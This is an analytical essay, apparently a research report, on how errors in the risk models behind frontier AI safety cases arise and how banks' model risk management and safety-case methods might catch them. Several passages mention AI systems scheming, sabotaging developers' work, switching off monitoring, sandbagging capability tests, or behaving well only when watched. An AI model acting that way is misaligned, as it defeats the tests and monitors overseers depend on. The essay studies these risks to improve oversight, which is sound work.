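# Errors in the risk models behind AI safety cases, and what banks' model risk management could offer

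## Background: safety cases, risk models and the models banks use

Companies that build the most capable AI systems justify training and releasing them with written arguments that the risk of catastrophe is low. Each argument rests on a risk model, which is the scenarios, assumptions, evidence and reasoning used to estimate, with or without numbers, how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A risk model can be wrong because an analyst left out a scenario, misjudged a probability or trusted a test that measured the wrong thing. A company that relies on it may then release a system more dangerous than it believes.

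Banks face a similar problem because they lend, trade and set aside reserves using models that may also be wrong. The practice of dealing with this problem is called model risk management. US regulators issued guidance on it in April 2011, in a letter numbered SR 11-7, and replaced that letter in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

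### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other fields, including aerospace, carmaking and healthcare, now use them too. Regulators in dangerous industries had traditionally checked designs against fixed rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of their own systems as a whole. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

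Engineers commonly break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company claims that its system cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, and offers as evidence that the system failed 95 of 100 hacking exercises. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two: that the exercises are no harder than real attacks, that the testers drew out the system's full ability, that nobody will soon attach better tools to it, and that the five successes do not matter. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between.

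Buhl and colleagues sketch what a complete safety case might look like for a system open to anyone with a free online account. Its scope includes an expiry condition. The developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for a limited amount of further training, and must write a new case once improvements exceed those allowances. The objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer lists capabilities that a system would need to cause such harm and argues that this one lacks them, and so could not cause it. The evidence consists of test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), the expert consultation that produced the list, and a forecast of what later improvements might add.

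Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it is sound. Testing cannot directly measure a frequency of one in ten million a year, so the argument depends almost entirely on the reasoning that leads from test scores to that figure.

Specialists disagree about how effective safety cases are. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, though there is little empirical evidence for that view and critics think they create false assurance. Feakins and colleagues defend the method but criticize AI safety cases, which companies tend to start when development has finished. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and not just because the planes did not crash in tests. A safety case that a company assembles only at the end risks becoming what safety engineers call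 "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

### From safety frameworks to risk reports

AI companies' general safety policies came before safety arguments about particular systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. Four more joined later, and twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

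A safety framework is a company's standing plan for all its most capable systems, whereas a safety case concerns one system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that most frameworks centre on if-then commitments. If tests show that a system has reached a stated capability, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, the company applies stated safeguards. Such a commitment contains an implicit risk model. The company assumes that a system below the threshold cannot do catastrophic harm, and that the safeguards will be enough for a system above it.

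That assumption was hardly tested while systems fell clearly short of the thresholds. But in 2025, several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new system had crossed one, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". So it published a separate assessment of the risk that the system would sabotage the company's work.

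Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had tried out the format the previous October in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's systems acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with a review by two of its own staff and another by METR.

Later in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework to require such documents regularly. A risk report here means an AI company's description and rating of the catastrophic risks from its systems. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months. The company must describe its threat models (the specific ways a system could cause a catastrophe), the evidence about what its systems can do and tend to do, its safeguards, and the risk that remains with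 those safeguards in place. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic limited its first report under the new policy to "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers three threat models, according to a LessWrong forum post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*.

A company could conclude in a risk report that the risk is high, so a risk report is not quite a safety case. But when a company uses the report to justify going ahead, the report serves the same purpose as a safety case and depends on a risk model in the same way.

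### Three things called a model

AI engineers, risk analysts and bankers mean different things by "model". From here on, "AI system" or "system" refers to what AI engineers call a model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini.

A risk model is an estimate of danger together with everything that went into it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. For example, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking experts which hacking tasks an AI system would have to complete before it added ten percentage points to the chance that a criminal group gets malicious software running inside a large US company.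 The experts' answers would link a laboratory test to a change in the chance of real damage.

Without such a link, we can infer little about risk from a test score. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not outputs, much as a car's top speed is an input to an estimate of road deaths. They found in late 2025 that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stopped at the scores. They also don't accept a safety case as a substitute for a risk model, because its writers do not set out to cover every scenario or estimate how likely each is. They think the risk model should come first and inform the safety case.

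Many AI risk models contain few numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that are usual in aviation and nuclear power. A judgement that a risk is "very low" still comes from a risk model, because someone had to choose the scenarios and weigh the evidence. Without numbers, the model is harder to notice and its errors are harder to find.

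In banking, "model" has a narrower meaning. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. One example is a formula that uses a borrower's income and past payments to predict how likely they are to default. A written argument about whether Claude might sabotage its own safety tests would not meet the definition. The Federal Reserve also excludes generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, from its guidance. Anyone who applies banks' model risk management to AI risk models is therefore arguing by analogy, and has to show that the analogy holds for each part of it.

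### What banks use models for

Banks rely on models in most of their financial decisions. The 2011 guidance (copy at FDIC, 2024) lists among their uses deciding whom to lend to, valuing the bank's holdings and measuring risk.

Banks use some models for valuation. For example, a bank that sells an unusual option, a contract giving the customer the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, may find no market price for it. The bank then calculates a price from the current share price, the time left and an assumption about how much the share price will swing. If that assumption is too low, the bank sells the option too cheaply, and its books show a profit until the shares move.

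Credit losses require a different calculation. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of mortgages and expects 2% of that money to go into default in a year and 40% of the defaulted amount to be lost. It multiplies the three figures and sets aside $8 million. If 4% defaults instead, the bank loses $16 million and the reserve covers half of it. This can happen even when the arithmetic is correct, for example if the 2% came from a decade in which house prices only rose.

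Banks' standard measure of trading risk is value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days. A bank with a one-day 99% value-at-risk of $50 million expects to lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. The figure does not measure how much more the bank could lose on those days.

### Who checks the figures

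Banks commonly divide risk management among three lines of defence, because a trader whose bonus depends on taking risks is a poor judge of the model that measures them. The first line is the traders and lending officers, who take the risks and answer for them. The second is a separate risk department, which sets limits and checks the figures and the models that produced them. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines, and assesses whether these checks work. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, auditors judge whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and effective, and would generally not repeat the validation of a model. External auditors can add a further check.

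AI companies have parts of this. According to *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, financial firms have one named person own each type of risk, and these owners meet regularly as a committee, but this was not yet standard practice in AI. Campos and colleagues want AI companies to appoint risk owners, have the board oversee senior managers' decisions about risk, and set up an audit function protected from peer pressure. The case for doing so is arguably stronger than in banking. A bank whose model fails loses its own money first, so it has some reason to want the error found, whereas if someone uses an AI system to make a biological weapon, the harm falls on everybody else.

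The evidence so far suggests that outside checking is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, credits five of them with fuller frameworks than before but notes that these sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, judges that even the new risk reports still rest largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

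An AI company that relies on a risk model needs to settle who checks it and what happens if the checker finds it inadequate. Anthropic has settled the first in some detail. Its own experts draft the risk report, and colleagues comment on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide both whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Anthropic also aims to have outsiders review its reports, but calls this an experiment and requires it only in certain circumstances. Its policy barely covers what happens when a reviewer rejects a risk model. The company "may" use internal comments to improve the report, and outside reviewers publish their disagreements, but nothing in the review procedure obliges Anthropic to change the risk model or to hold back a system in the meantime.

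## The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong

Suppose an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is right only if the reasoning behind it is right, and experts make mistakes. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed how to allow for such mistakes. They wrote about asteroids, nuclear tests and particle colliders, but their method applies to any argument that a disaster is very unlikely, including an AI company's safety case.

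They call the catastrophe X, and write A for the statement that the argument is sound. The experts have estimated P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Whoever decides whether to go ahead needs P(X), the probability of the catastrophe once we allow for the possibility of a flaw. A standard rule of probability connects the two:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

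Here P(not A) is the chance that the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it is. Ord and colleagues suppose that the one-in-a-billion argument seems very solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe would be only one in 1,000 even if it were flawed. Multiplying these gives one in a million, which brings P(X) to just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. Even if they had declared the catastrophe impossible, making P(X|A) zero, P(X) would still be one in a million.

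Suppose a company puts the risk of catastrophe from a new AI system at 0.1%. A reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the company's argument is seriously flawed, and that the risk would be 5% if it were. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 80% of 0.1%, or 0.08%, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 20% of 5%, or 1%. The total risk is about 1.1%, eleven times the company's estimate.

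These figures are invented, but they show where further work would lower the total most. If the company gathered evidence that halved its 0.1% estimate and left the reviewer's two estimates unchanged, the total would fall only to 1.04%. If it checked the argument well enough to halve the chance of a flaw, the total would fall to about 0.6%. Such flaws are second-order errors, meaning errors in the risk assessment as distinct from the hazard it assesses.

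### How arguments go wrong

Ord and colleagues used the retraction rate of scientific papers to estimate roughly how often careful arguments are flawed. In a large database of biomedical research, the rate was about six in 100,000. But a statistical study estimated that it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals also fail to retract many flawed papers, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

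Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, uses such rates to estimate the chance of an error in a particle collider's safety assessment at roughly one in 10 to one in 100. The one in 10 figure comes from a study that found flaws in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most of these were rounding and copying mistakes, which often leave a paper's conclusion intact. Only a flaw that could change the answer matters for the formula, so one in 10 looks too high on this evidence.

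A reviewer can't tell from an overall error rate where to look for mistakes, so Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The model applies that theory to the case at hand, for example through the choice of which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. This sense of "model" is narrower than "risk model", which covers all three parts. The theory and the model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's account of gravity is adequate for many problems, though it is not exactly true. The chance that the whole argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculations are correct.

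Calculation errors are common even when people are trying hard to avoid them. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, with patients' lives at stake. Risk analysts probably make fewer errors, but Ord and colleagues doubt that their error rate is many orders of magnitude lower. They suggest one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations as a reasonable guess.

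The standard example of a model error is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test of March 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy. Even a careful model can give a wrong answer if the theory behind it is inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about.

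Each kind of error could occur in an AI safety case. A bug in a test's scoring script would be a calculation error, and a missing route to harm would be a model error. If systems' behaviour in tests were a poor guide to their behaviour in use, the theory behind most AI safety testing would be inadequate.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro may contain a model error. The company argued that the system could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). It reasoned that a system would need situational awareness (a grasp of what it is and what setting it is in) and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and Gemini had fallen short on tests of these abilities. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside researchers dispute the premise about stealth.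 They point out that in 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither incident required stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change.

Both of these were accidents, so they do not prove that a scheming system could do the same on purpose. But they count against Google DeepMind's supporting claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found little support for that claim beyond a short paragraph of analogy. If the claim is false, the company's conclusion could be wrong even if all its test results are correct. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had relied on the safety case in deciding to deploy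 Gemini or had written it only as research.

### The collider report

Experts found a flaw in a published argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would not destroy the Earth. Some people had feared that its collisions might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. A key analysis in the safety report was based on the survival of the stars, even though cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions throughout the universe. It put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

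The analysis took around 30 steps to reach its risk estimate of two in a billion. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. The possibility of error would then add less than two in a billion to the risk only if the chance of disaster given an error were below about one in 1.5 million.

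In 2005, five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. The Earth's survival so far is not sufficient evidence of safety, because any observers would find their planet intact whether such disasters are rare or common. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect, their upper limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year. The case supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts can easily miss a flaw, and it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

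### Uncertain inputs and dishonest reports

Risk analysts already allow for uncertainty about a model's inputs, which they call parameter uncertainty, by giving each input a range. Suppose that an AI company believes its monitoring software catches between 85% and 95% of sabotage attempts, and calculates the risk at both ends of the range. This covers doubt about the catch rate but not the possibility that the AI system could switch the monitoring off, which the calculation leaves out. The designers of Castle Bravo could likewise have tried every plausible value of every input they had and still have missed the effect of the lithium-7.

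Analysts often distinguish parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether they have chosen the right model. Ord and colleagues consider this distinction too crude for their purpose because it leaves out arithmetic errors and failures of the background theory.

They also set deliberate fraud aside. A company that knowingly understates a risk is hiding a better estimate, so outsiders need ways to find out what it knows. If the company is honest but its argument is flawed, someone has to find the flaw. In practice the two cases can be hard to tell apart, because people who hope for a particular answer tend, without realising it, to build models that produce it. An AI system could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, in which case its developer could report the result honestly and still be misled.

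### Why a second argument has to be independent

No amount of checking can bring the chance of a flaw in an argument to zero, but adding a second argument for the same conclusion can make the chance that both are flawed much lower than the chance that the first one is. Suppose two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If they are independent, so that a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other no more likely, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

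Now suppose that both arguments rely on the same assumption, which has a one in 10,000 chance of being false. Each argument still has a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw overall. But if the shared assumption is false, both arguments are flawed, so the chance that both are flawed is just over one in 10,000. That is about a hundred times higher than if their flaws were independent, even though the shared assumption accounts for only a tenth of each argument's chance of being flawed.

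Ord and colleagues give a good example of layered arguments, in which each argument matters only if the one before it fails. It concerns the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva run by the physics laboratory CERN. Critics worried that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any such black hole should evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it should at least keep its electric charge, but then black holes made naturally by cosmic rays would be just as dangerous, and evidently they are not. If black holes could both last and lose their charge, either they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth in its natural lifetime, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

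The people who assessed the risk were less independent than their arguments. According to Johnson, all five members of CERN's safety assessment group, including Mangano, came from its own Theory Division. Johnson also traces how the case for safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that CERN's might. In 2003 a CERN group relied instead on the argument that any black holes would evaporate. The next year a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned whether this would happen, and CERN commissioned the work that became the 2008 analysis.

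Johnson suggests this could be a sign that researchers were looking for support for a conclusion they had already reached. We would also expect it from scientists who take criticism seriously and repair their arguments. Either way, one rationale had proved mistaken and CERN had stopped relying on another, which is a poor basis for being nearly certain about the third.

Independence is hard to establish for AI systems too. A company might argue that its tests show a system has no tendency to sabotage its work, and separately that its monitors would catch any attempt. If the system could tell when it was being watched and behaved well only then, both arguments could fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far several techniques for making AI systems behave as intended share causes of failure. It recommends that researchers prioritize safety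 techniques that are unlikely to fail when the leading ones do. The analysis is theoretical and covers only a sample of techniques, so a company cannot use it to decide how much credit to give a second safeguard.

### Objections

A mistake could just as well have made the risk look too high. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but argue that a very low estimate can rise much further than it can fall. The possibility of overestimating the risk still matters for an AI company that has deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. Suppose that in the example above, half of the possible flaws made the risk look too high, and the true risk in those cases was zero. The average risk given a flaw would then be 2.5% instead of 5%, and the total would be about 0.6%, which is still nearly six times the company's figure.

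The correction matters less when the stated risk is already high. With the small illustrative error term that Ord and colleagues use, a risk of 0.001% doubles to 0.002%, while a risk of 10% rises only to 10.001%. In the AI example, if the company had stated 10% and the reviewer's estimates had stayed the same, the corrected total would have been only 9%. Price (2023) notes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are very far from tiny. Anyone who accepts those estimates has enough reason to worry without any correction. But companies justify releasing their systems by arguing that the risk is low, and the correction matters most when the stated risk is low.

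The complaint that nobody can estimate the two new quantities is harder to answer. Ord and colleagues themselves say that we have very little idea how likely a disaster is if the collider's safety report is wrong. The total depends heavily on these guesses, as the following calculations show for a company that states a risk of 0.1%.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if the risk given a flaw is 0.5% | Total if it is 5% | Total if it is 20% |
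|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | 0.35% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 0.18% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 40% | 0.26% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

The highest total is almost 70 times the lowest, so we can't use the formula to find the true risk. We can use it to work out how confident someone would have to be to accept the company's figure as it stands. Ord and colleagues use it this way for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety report had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious error, then the chance that the Earth would be destroyed, given such an error, would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

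We can do the same for the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, which aimed to keep the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. If that argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance of such an event given a flaw would have to be below one in 100,000 per year. The developer would need to justify that figure without relying on the original argument.

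Some critics think this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. For AI, Price replies instead that the objection applies to tiny probabilities, and the claimed ones are not tiny. This reply works against people who dismiss the danger altogether, but it is less useful when a company claims that a particular system poses a one in ten million risk.

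The objection has some force for the collider, because Ord and colleagues could find no plausible set of numbers that would clear it without further argument. CERN started the machine anyway in 2008, and no disaster followed. That is almost no evidence about who was right, since a one in a million risk would almost certainly have passed without incident too. The formula only produces a probability, so people still have to decide how much risk to accept and for what benefit.

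Finally, the reasoning of Ord and colleagues might itself be flawed. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that it is, and that we should then take experts' figures at face value. The one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that the one-in-a-million figure is right. The same doubt weakens the AI example more, because the correction there was smaller. The total would fall from 1.1% to about 0.2%, or twice the company's figure.

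### How safety engineers express confidence

Safety engineers have approached the problem by asking how much confidence an argument deserves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20 can predict sunshine tomorrow and separately report 95% confidence in that prediction. Nobody has a comparable record of safety cases for powerful AI systems, so confidence has to come from examining the argument.

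Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, which the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. Engineers first build an argument in which evidence supports each claim and the steps between claims are logically valid as far as possible. They then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. Suppose a company claims it could take a dangerous system offline within a day, and cites a successful drill. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim, for example with a real incident in which the shutdown took three days. An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, perhaps because the record of the drill is unreliable. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, staff who performed well in the drill might hesitate to follow the procedure when a real shutdown would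 cost the company money.

Until the engineers resolve a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the conclusion that the system is safe. They can accept a leftover doubt only if they show that it poses negligible risk. They aim for what *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls indefeasibility, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

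A simple way to measure progress is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that some researchers write the number of defeaters resolved next to the number found, such as 8 out of 10. The ratio does not show how much confidence we should gain from resolving those eight, and it cannot include defeaters that nobody has thought of.

Probabilities are more informative but harder to defend. Barrett and colleagues tried them on a small part of a hypothetical cybersecurity argument. The claim was that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. To do this, the company had to detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within the next five, and shut the system down within one more. The argument had seven components, including the assumptions that link these claims to their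 evidence and to each other. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, because the doubts about each one accumulate. A full safety case would have many more components.

Barrett and colleagues combined the components with two rules that Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed. One multiplies together the confidence in each component, and the other adds up the doubts about them. Both rules penalise thoroughness, because each additional claim that is less than certain lowers the result. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. In their new method, the calculation depends on how the claims support the conclusion.

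For example, engineers might use two techniques to show that a program contains no unreachable code, which is considered hazardous because a fault could activate it. Suppose testing alone would make them 95% confident and an automated analysis of the code alone would make them 90% confident, so their doubts are 5% and 10%. If the techniques fail independently, the engineers can multiply these doubts to get a combined doubt of 0.5%. But if the analysis only rules out problems that testing had already ruled out, their doubt remains 5%.

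Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that the engineers are only 90% confident that the techniques are independent enough, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get about 89.5%. This is less than the 95% that testing gave on its own, because multiplying in this way sets confidence to zero if the techniques overlap, even though testing would still provide some. So even the improved method can give odd results if someone applies the formula mechanically.

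The new method also does not help the seven-day shutdown argument. Each step depends on the one before, so it is correct to multiply the confidence levels. With the illustrative figures of 48% for detecting the attack, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for shutting the system down, confidence in the whole argument is about 22%.

Many specialists distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour, and asks reviewers to record why they dismissed a defeater so that others can check. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves treat probability as an addition to logical scrutiny, useful mainly for comparing arguments and finding their weak points. Barrett and colleagues came to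 a similar view after trying to use probabilities. They found that reliable numbers were hard to get, but that producing them could improve the safety case.

A confidence figure is also only part of the input to Ord and colleagues' formula. Someone who is 95% confident in a safety case sees a 5% chance that it is wrong, but that figure doesn't measure how dangerous the system would be if the case were wrong. Assurance 2.0 requires engineers to assess the risk from each remaining doubt, but Barrett and colleagues found no procedure in it for doing so. They add that the assessment may be nearly impossible when the doubt concerns a kind of attack that nobody has seen before.

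AI may now be making flawed safety arguments harder to recognise. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this may no longer hold, because AI tools can produce coherent-looking documents without any human understanding the system. They want decision-makers to list the simplifications in an argument, justify each as "true enough" for the decision, and show that they can explain and challenge the reasoning themselves. They applied the procedure to a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried the proposed tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

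### Are AI companies overconfident?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accused AI companies of ignoring this problem. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The three examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept, described a process for putting probabilities on risks, or adequately allowed for tests that miss a dangerous ability. Collman and colleagues contrast this with mature industries, which assume they have probably overlooked something important and plan for it.

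Their best example is from Anthropic's framework of March 2025. The company promised a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. The same document left out the danger of extremely persuasive AI systems, on the grounds that it was not yet well enough understood. But a company should be less sure that a risk is low when it understands the danger poorly, so this was not a reason to leave persuasion out. Anthropic could have justified the omission with an estimate that the risk from persuasion was below some stated figure.

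Collman and colleagues also suspect that the companies avoid numbers because an honest total would discourage investors and alarm politicians. Their main evidence is that the companies have this incentive. The lack of numbers fits just as well with safety engineers' distrust of quantification, and most of those engineers have no AI system to sell. The frameworks they criticised are also now old. Anthropic has since begun to publish risk reports, though it still gave its conclusion about sabotage in words ("very low") rather than as a number.

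Collman and colleagues expect the objection that people would only say the numbers were wrong, and answer that this is largely the point of publishing them. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 supports both the objection and the answer. NASA's managers used a figure of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the disaster as a case of managers relying on unjustified figures and passing over engineers' concerns about how the booster seals would behave in the cold. But because both groups gave numbers, Feynman could also show that their estimates were a factor of 1,000 apart.

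According to Johnson, physicists at CERN avoided probabilities in the debate over black holes, and CERN told its officials to say that the chance of disaster was zero. That left outsiders no figure to dispute. A company that rates a risk "very low" is more candid than one that says zero, but a reviewer who wants to adjust that rating for the chance that the argument is flawed still has to guess what number the company meant.

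## How an AI company's risk model is built and where it can be wrong

To know where to look for a flaw in a risk assessment, a reviewer has to understand how the company got from its evidence to a phrase such as "very low". The steps are easiest to see in a simple case of criminal misuse. Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of misalignment follows the same pattern but has many more places where it could be wrong.

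### Scenarios and estimates

The first half of risk modelling is building scenarios. Analysts start with a hazard, such as an AI system that is good at hacking, and write down every step between it and the harm. For ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, a criminal group might get access to the AI system, get useful help from it, break into a company, and do its damage before anyone intervenes. Engineers' standard tools for this include fault trees, which work backwards from the harm through everything that could cause it, and event trees, which follow each way an event could develop, depending on which safeguards work.

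The second half, estimation, can use numbers, words or something in between. The British government's National Risk Register, for example, places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid, with bands for how likely each is and how much damage it would do.

A company needs estimates to decide which scenarios to spend money on, and it needs scenarios to see what its estimates have left out. Touzet and colleagues found that AI researchers mostly work on the two separately. They quantify whatever they already know how to measure, which may not be the most important step in a scenario. Published scenarios also tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks, and to stop before any actual harm occurs. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.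 Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially when a system's abilities depend on the prompts and tools its users supply.

### From a test score to a claim about harm

Suppose criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year against a country's mid-sized companies, 5% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The yearly damage is $100 million. A developer now finds that its new system can solve 60% of a set of hacking exercises. This score is not part of the calculation, so someone has to judge how the system would change the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success.

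Analysts usually get such a judgement through expert elicitation, which means asking several specialists the same precise questions and combining their answers. They might ask how many attempts criminals would make, and what share would succeed, if every group had a system with this score. If the experts' median answers were 1,500 attempts and an 8% success rate, the damage would be $240 million, of which the system accounts for $140 million.

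The experts would not be certain, so they also give ranges of 1,000 to 3,000 attempts and 5% to 15% success. At the bottom of both ranges, the system adds no damage. At the top, the damage is $900 million, of which the system adds $800 million. Analysts can estimate how likely the outcomes in between are with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from each range thousands of times and records the damage each time.

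Modelers also have to specify whether the two quantities move together. Suppose for simplicity that each is equally likely to be at the top or bottom of its range. If they are independent, there is a 25% chance that both are at the top, and the average damage is $400 million. But a system that makes attacks easier would probably also attract more attackers. If the two always rose together, the chance that both are at the top would be 50%, and the average damage would be $500 million. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

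These figures are invented, but AI companies make similar jumps from scores to conclusions. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes CoBench, an Anthropic test that measures how often a system can find the root cause of technical problems the company's staff have already solved. Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic uses internally, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a system able to replace its research staff entirely would score about 85%, so the result supports its claim that Model 2 could not replace them entirely.

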